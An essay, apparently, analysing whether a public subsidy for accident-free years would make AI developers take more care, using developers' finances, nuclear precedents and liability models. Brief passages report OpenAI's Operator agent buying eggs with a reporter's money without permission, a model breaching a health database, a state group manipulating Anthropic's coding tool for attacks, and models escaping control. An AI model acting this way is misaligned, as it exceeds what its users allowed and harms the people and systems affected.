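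### Fees for running nuclear sites

The US Department of Energy comes closer to using public money as a reward. It pays companies to run its nuclear laboratories and weapons plants, and agrees to cover their liability for nuclear accidents. A contractor would therefore normally pay victims nothing, even if it had been careless. But a serious safety failure can cost it some or all of its fee for that period. The loss is at least 26 per cent for the most serious failures and smaller for less serious ones.

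The department used this power after a drum of radioactive waste packed at Los Alamos National Laboratory burst in an underground store in New Mexico in February 2014. The store then stopped accepting waste for about three years. The department cut the laboratory contractor's fee for the year by about 90 per cent, or more than $50 million, and took back a one-year contract extension that the contractor had already earned.

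This shows that a government can withhold a large payment from an important contractor without closing the site, but not that the threat of withholding it made the site safer. The accident happened while the contractor's fee was already at risk. The department also applies similar terms at its other large sites, so there is no obvious group of contractors without them to compare with.

The fee is also small compared with the harm. A contractor with the same risks and costs of care as the firm in the running example, but only a $60 million fee to lose, would reduce the accident probability from 10 to 9.7 per cent. If an accident also lost it the contract, and with it the same fee for each of the next ten years, its stake would rise to about $430 million at a 10 per cent discount rate, and it would reduce the probability to 7.9 per cent.

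Unlike Strand's government, the department can see some of the care its contractors take. It can cut the fee for a serious breach of safety rules even if nobody is hurt, which gives contractors a reason to be careful even in the many years when carelessness would not have caused an accident. Because the department already has to pay contractors to run the sites, making that payment depend on safety costs less than creating a new subsidy, though contractors may ask for a higher fee in return for the risk of losing it.

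### Why rare accidents are hard to study

Even if a government introduced a full no-accident subsidy, it could take decades to find out whether it worked. Suppose the subsidy halved a plant's yearly risk of an accident from 1 to 0.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 4,700 years of plant operation with the subsidy and as many without it. With 100 plants in each group, the study would take 47 years.

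Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting smaller failures, such as leaks or breaches of safety rules. But a firm might reduce these without making a catastrophe less likely, especially if it knew the government was using them to judge the policy. For the rarest disasters, the case for the subsidy therefore has to rest mainly on theory and on how firms behave when accidents are smaller and more frequent.

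## What the policy would mean for AI developers

Strand's subsidy is meant for firms that can't pay for the harm they could do. Several AI developers could now pay for a very large accident, so whether they are judgment-proof depends on how bad a catastrophe the policy is intended to prevent.

### How much developers could pay

Trout found in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay an unexpected $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Each had assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Many startups would have gone bankrupt, such as Mistral, with revenue of about $30 million a year, and Cohere, with about $100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, might have survived by raising more money, but only if news of the loss didn't frighten investors away.

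The leading startups have become much richer since then. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows that it ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. A $20 billion liability would have taken almost all of it. By September 2026 the company had about $131.8 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *How Will Anthropic Fund Its Massive $900B Spending Commitment*. The share sale in November raised about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, so the company could now pay a $20 billion liability ten times over.

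OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. It expects to use up $45 billion this year and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), so a $20 billion liability would equal about five months of its current cash burn. Elon Musk's xAI now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

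Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, so his test shows how much insurance would add to what developers can already pay. A catastrophe could cost far more. Friedman compares Anthropic's cash with the cost of two disasters. Anthropic could now cover the roughly $125 billion of damage done by Hurricane Katrina, but its cash would pay for little more than 1 per cent of the estimated $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States. Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

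### Whether limited assets are the main problem

Trout once agreed with Weil that limited assets were the main reason AI developers would take too little care. He changed his mind after looking at the developers' finances. He thinks Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash in case of an accident.

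He gives more weight to the race for customers. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its previous year's revenue, which makes sense only if they expected it to win a large share of an enormous market. A startup that falls behind may lose its funding long before a rare catastrophe could bankrupt it. Competition pushes developers to fix errors that customers notice, such as invented facts, but a developer wins few customers by preparing for a disaster that has never happened.

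Safety research also benefits rivals, who can copy a new method without paying to develop it. Developers share a reputation too, so a careless one could bring a public backlash and tighter regulation on its competitors, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did for the whole American nuclear industry. Trout adds that founders in a young industry tend to be overconfident.

Trout cites reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous abilities, or ran them only after releasing a model, as evidence that they neglect catastrophic risks. OpenAI also disbanded its team for controlling superhuman AI, and 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers in one survey wanted safety research to have a higher priority. But judgment-proof developers would neglect these risks too, so the evidence fits either explanation. Trout's question about Altman and Musk doesn't distinguish between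 the two explanations either. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, another $20 billion is only 2 per cent of it, so Shavell's model would also predict little change.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives Trout some support. In its model, a developer supplies an AI system to several competing businesses. The developer may spend too little on making the system safer because the businesses keep part of the benefit. Limited assets play no role in this underinvestment. However, the model covers small, frequent errors, not catastrophes.

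Friedman thinks limited assets and the race between developers make each other worse. If he is right, a subsidy of D − A would lead developers to take more care, but still too little, because it corrects only for the harm they can't pay for.

### A subsidy for a trillion-dollar harm

Strand wrote about environmental accidents, so applying his formula to AI is an inference from his model. Suppose a developer could cause a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm, and the state could take $100 billion from it afterwards. The first-best subsidy would be

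S = D − A = $1,000 billion − $100 billion = $900 billion

This is the running example with every dollar amount a thousand times larger. A 10 per cent risk would be very high for a catastrophe, so the version with rarer accidents fits better. In that version, the yearly risk is 1 per cent without care and 0.5 per cent with efficient care, which costs $2.5 billion. Under liability alone, the developer would spend $25 million on care and the risk would be 0.95 per cent.

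The subsidy would reduce expected harm plus the cost of care from about $9.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. To save that $2 billion, the state would expect to pay a net $895 billion a year to a single developer. This is nearly as much as the $900.9 billion Anthropic has promised to spend on computing power and leases over many years. With accidents this rare, even a small subsidy would again be worth paying only if λ were below about 0.0046.

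Deferring the reward would cut the cost to about $89 billion a year per developer if a catastrophe also ended that developer's right to future payments. With five such developers, the state would pay more than $440 billion a year to prevent about one catastrophe every 44 years.

### What the state could seize

Under Strand's policy, the government takes everything the firm owns after an accident, but much of what makes an AI developer valuable would be hard to take. Trout notes that startups' assets consist mostly of algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff, which lose much of their value in a bankruptcy. Staff may also leave, and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

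The state could seize a model's weights, but they might not be worth much. Newer models soon overtake older ones, and the state would hesitate to sell a model that had just helped cause a catastrophe. Developers also rent much of their computing power from other companies rather than owning it.

Long-term contracts can be a burden to whoever takes over. More than $70 billion of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments falls due within a year. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that many of these agreements either cannot be cancelled or require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the computing power. If suppliers claimed the full $900.9 billion in a bankruptcy and ranked equally with victims owed $1 trillion, victims would receive about 53 cents of every dollar available. Some suppliers are better protected than victims would be. Mint's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Google has promised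 to cover $19 billion of Anthropic's data-centre leases if Anthropic becomes insolvent.

Sharing the money with suppliers would leave victims with less, but it would not make the developer less careful, since its owners would lose the money either way. Owners do have less at stake if they take money out before an accident. In Anthropic's listing, existing shareholders sold about 24 million shares at $83 each, and the company's creditors cannot reach the roughly $2 billion they received. The $100 billion in the example is about half of Anthropic's cash after the listing. A government might collect much less if the company had already spent its cash on computing power.

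### Future profits as a reward for safety

A catastrophe could also cost a developer's owners the profits they expect in later years. Trout criticises the standard model of judgment-proof firms for counting only what a firm owns today. After its first day of trading, Anthropic had a market value of around $2 trillion. If a catastrophe would destroy that value, the owners already have a powerful reason to avoid one, and the subsidy given by the formula is much smaller.

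| Harm | Subsidy if owners would lose $100 billion | Subsidy if owners would lose $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $125 billion, as in Hurricane Katrina | $25 billion | None |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | None |
| $16 trillion, as in the coronavirus pandemic | $15.9 trillion | $14 trillion |

For a $1 trillion harm, Anthropic's owners would have twice as much to lose as is needed to make them take efficient care. The state would get the effect of the subsidy without paying for it, as long as the owners expected to lose their shares.

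Owners might not lose their whole stake if an AI developer could not pay for the harm it caused. Trout expects governments to see leading developers as too important to the economy and national security to let them fail. Governments could help through cheap loans, new public contracts or an open bailout. If owners expected to keep 60 per cent of the value of a $2 trillion company, they would stand to lose only $800 billion, and the state would have to add a $200 billion subsidy. A law that cancelled the old shares before any rescue would put the owners' full stake at risk again at little public cost, as long as the government kept to it.

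Share prices also move quickly. The valuation expert Aswath Damodaran puts Anthropic's 2036 revenue at $200 billion in his worst case and $1.5 trillion in his best, according to Asianet Newsable. If the company's market value fell to $200 billion, the owners' stake would again be far below the harm. Such a fall would probably come when the company was struggling to pay for its computing power, which is also when it would be most tempted to cut corners on safety.

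### Whether a subsidy would speed up the race

Future profits give a developer a reason to be safe, but they also make delay expensive. Suppose that holding back a model for six months would cut the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, but would let rivals take 5 per cent of the developer's $2 trillion market value. The developer would lose $100 billion and gain at most $20 billion from the lower risk. A $900 billion subsidy would add only $9 billion to that gain, so the developer would still release the model without delay.

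Most of the $100 billion would go to rivals, so the delay would cost society much less than it cost the developer. If the cost to society were below $10 billion, the delay would be worthwhile, but no developer would choose it alone. A rule that delayed every developer at once would remove most of each developer's loss. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety research.

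AI developers could use the subsidy to race each other faster. A yearly payment of $89 billion would more than cover the $70 billion that Anthropic has to spend on infrastructure over the next 12 months, and would be more than four times what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. The state could keep the money in a trust for several years and forbid developers to borrow against it, but investors might still put more money into a company they expected to receive it.

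On the other hand, a developer could collect the subsidy without releasing anything new. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a subsidy of $89 billion a year would be more than its customers pay it. That might persuade a developer to pause if it didn't expect much larger profits later. Competitors outside the programme, including those in other countries, wouldn't have this reason to pause.

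Some developers may take care even without a subsidy. After the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would resist business and political pressure. If Anthropic would keep that promise without a subsidy, paying it one would not make its systems any safer.

### Who would decide that nothing had happened

Investigators might not find the cause of a catastrophe that cost $1 trillion. For example, an epidemic that began with an AI-designed virus could look natural, and the developer would keep collecting its subsidy. If investigators could trace only two in three catastrophes to the developer responsible, the state would have to raise the one-year subsidy from $900 billion to $1.4 trillion to give developers the same incentive to be careful.

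The policy would also have to cover smaller incidents. Business Today, for example, mentions a report that an OpenAI model breached a database belonging to Australia's health system. If a developer lost the whole subsidy after any accident, $900 billion could depend on whether an official decided that such a breach counted as one. Under Sproul and Zilberman's threshold, the developer would lose only an amount equal to the harm it did, but someone would still have to estimate that harm in dollars.

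Outsiders would need much better access to developers to make these decisions. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers reveal so little about their safety practices that checking them is left largely to the developers themselves or to evaluators under contract. Developers may also use their most advanced models internally for long periods without regulators seeing them. An evaluator who depended on a developer for work would find it hard to report something that would cost the developer $900 billion. The paper suggests that a federal body could certify developers' practices, and it points to aviation, where software makers must keep records that public authorities can audit.

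Competing developers could do some of the checking. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects their plants, and an operator must belong to it to buy insurance from the industry's mutual insurer. Trout describes how the institute once forced out a plant owner's top executives by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Operators had a reason to police one another because an accident at any plant hurt them all. A subsidy would give AI developers more reason to do the same if they all lost it after any catastrophe, but not if each developer earned it separately.

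### When somebody else misuses the model

The person who causes a catastrophe may have no connection with the developer. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic's filing describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the company's coding tool to try to break into about 30 targets, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic said it detected the operation in September 2025.

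The state could pay the subsidy unless the developer's safeguards were inadequate. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators are liable for harm done by others if they failed to provide adequate security, and they want AI developers to remain responsible for misuse too. Under this rule, though, inspectors would have to judge how good the safeguards were, and Strand designed his policy for cases where the government can't observe care.

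Alternatively, the state could withhold the subsidy after any catastrophe in which the developer's model played a part. The developer would sometimes lose the money because of an attack it couldn't have prevented. This would not weaken its incentive, because each improvement in its safeguards would still add the same amount to its chance of being paid.

Withholding a subsidy has an advantage over damages when attackers need two developers' models. If either developer could have stopped the attack, each should have the full $1 trillion at stake. Ordinary damages would be split between them, halving each one's incentive, but the state could withhold the entire subsidy from both.

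The policy works less well when attackers can choose among several models. A developer's strong safeguards might drive them to a competitor, and the developer would keep its $900 billion even though the catastrophe happened. The safeguards would prevent harm only if every model that could help the attackers had similar ones, including models whose weights anyone can download.

### Paying for safety work instead

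Other proposals would reward developers for working on safety, whether or not an accident follows. Trout cites two proposals for tax incentives, one by Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel and one by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. If the government can observe this work, paying for it directly costs far less than rewarding developers for every year without a catastrophe.

Suppose the state pays a share s of what a developer spends on care, for example through a tax credit. With only its assets at stake, the developer chooses the level of care where

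−p′(x) · A = 1 − s

Care is efficient when −p′(x) · D = 1, so the right share is

s = 1 − A/D

For the developer with $100 billion and a possible harm of $1 trillion, the credit should cover 90 per cent of the cost of care. The credit would cost the public $2.25 billion a year, compared with $895 billion for the one-year subsidy or about $89 billion for the deferred one.

A credit that generous would give developers a strong reason to describe ordinary research as safety work. Trout observes that safety spending is hard to separate from spending that makes a product better. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Jacobs's report on its accounts. If it could label all of that as safety work, a 90 per cent credit would cost more than $17 billion. The credit would also not reward care that never appears as an expense, such as a manager's willingness to listen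 to a worried engineer.

Many developers would get nothing from an ordinary tax credit because they have no profits to tax. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The government would have to pay such companies in cash or let them use the credit later.

The no-accident subsidy doesn't reward a developer for research that lowers other developers' risk, but research grants can correct this. Suppose a new method for controlling AI systems would cost $3 billion to develop and would cut the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe at each of five developers by 0.1 percentage points, reducing expected harm by $5 billion in total. A developer with a full $1 trillion at stake would gain only $1 billion from its own lower risk, so it wouldn't develop the method. A grant of slightly more than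 $2 billion would make development worthwhile. Trout likewise considers public grants essential for research that benefits the whole industry.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) examines another reward for safety work. The government could give developers immunity from lawsuits if they accepted outside audits and disclosed how they operate. This would cost taxpayers nothing at first, but the developer in the example would no longer risk losing $100 billion in court. For immunity to reduce accidents, the audits would have to prevent more of them than the threat of that loss does. One of Haykel's examples shows how safeguards can fail. OpenAI designed Operator, an AI agent that carries out tasks online, to ask before making a purchase, but it spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission.

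### Extinction

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's filing describes AI as a possible existential risk to humanity. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5 per cent. After such an event, no court could award damages and nobody would be left to receive them. The threat of confiscation would not deter owners any further, because they would already have lost everything.

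A reward for safe years could still work, since the state would pay it while people were alive to collect it. But no state could pay the amount the formula requires. Even if the harm were valued at only $1 million for each of the world's roughly 8 billion people, and at nothing for future generations, it would total $8,000 trillion, dozens of times the world's annual output.

Developers also have their own lives at stake, which should matter more to them than any subsidy. If they take the risk anyway, they may think it is small or believe that somebody else will take it if they don't. Friedman quotes Musk as saying that he held back on AI and humanoid robots for fear of making *Terminator* real, then decided that they were coming whether or not he took part. A subsidy does little to change either belief. If a precaution would cut the risk by one percentage point but the developer expected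 only a tenth of that reduction, a $900 billion subsidy would have only a tenth of its intended effect.

A risk-based fee for state insurance doesn't depend on what the developer believes. Trout notes that for extinction, such a fee would in effect be a tax on risk. If the harm is valued at $8,000 trillion, a yearly risk of one in 10,000 would cost a developer $800 billion a year. No startup could pay that for long, so it would have to make its systems safer or stop. Limited assets matter less under a fee than under liability for damages, because the fee is due before any harm occurs and a firm that can't pay it isn't allowed to operate.

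The government would have difficulty choosing a risk estimate because, as Trout acknowledges, experts disagree widely about catastrophic risks. If it put the risk at one in a million instead, the charge would fall to $8 billion, which the richest developers could easily pay. At the higher estimate, the charge would in effect ban anything the government considers too dangerous, and a direct rule could do the same without putting a price on every life.

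Such a rule would have to apply before a developer releases a model because, as Kierans and colleagues point out, a model could escape control or be stolen during development. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Friedman warns that fixed technical limits can go out of date as developers find ways to build dangerous abilities into smaller models. According to Moran, some advocacy groups have gone to court before any catastrophe has happened, accusing Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of causing one.

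Trout expects policies aimed at smaller catastrophes to also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated, as they would be if better control of AI systems prevented both. A no-accident subsidy might then help indirectly. But it would give developers little reason to pay for a precaution that prevented only extinction, because nobody would be left afterward to withhold the subsidy.
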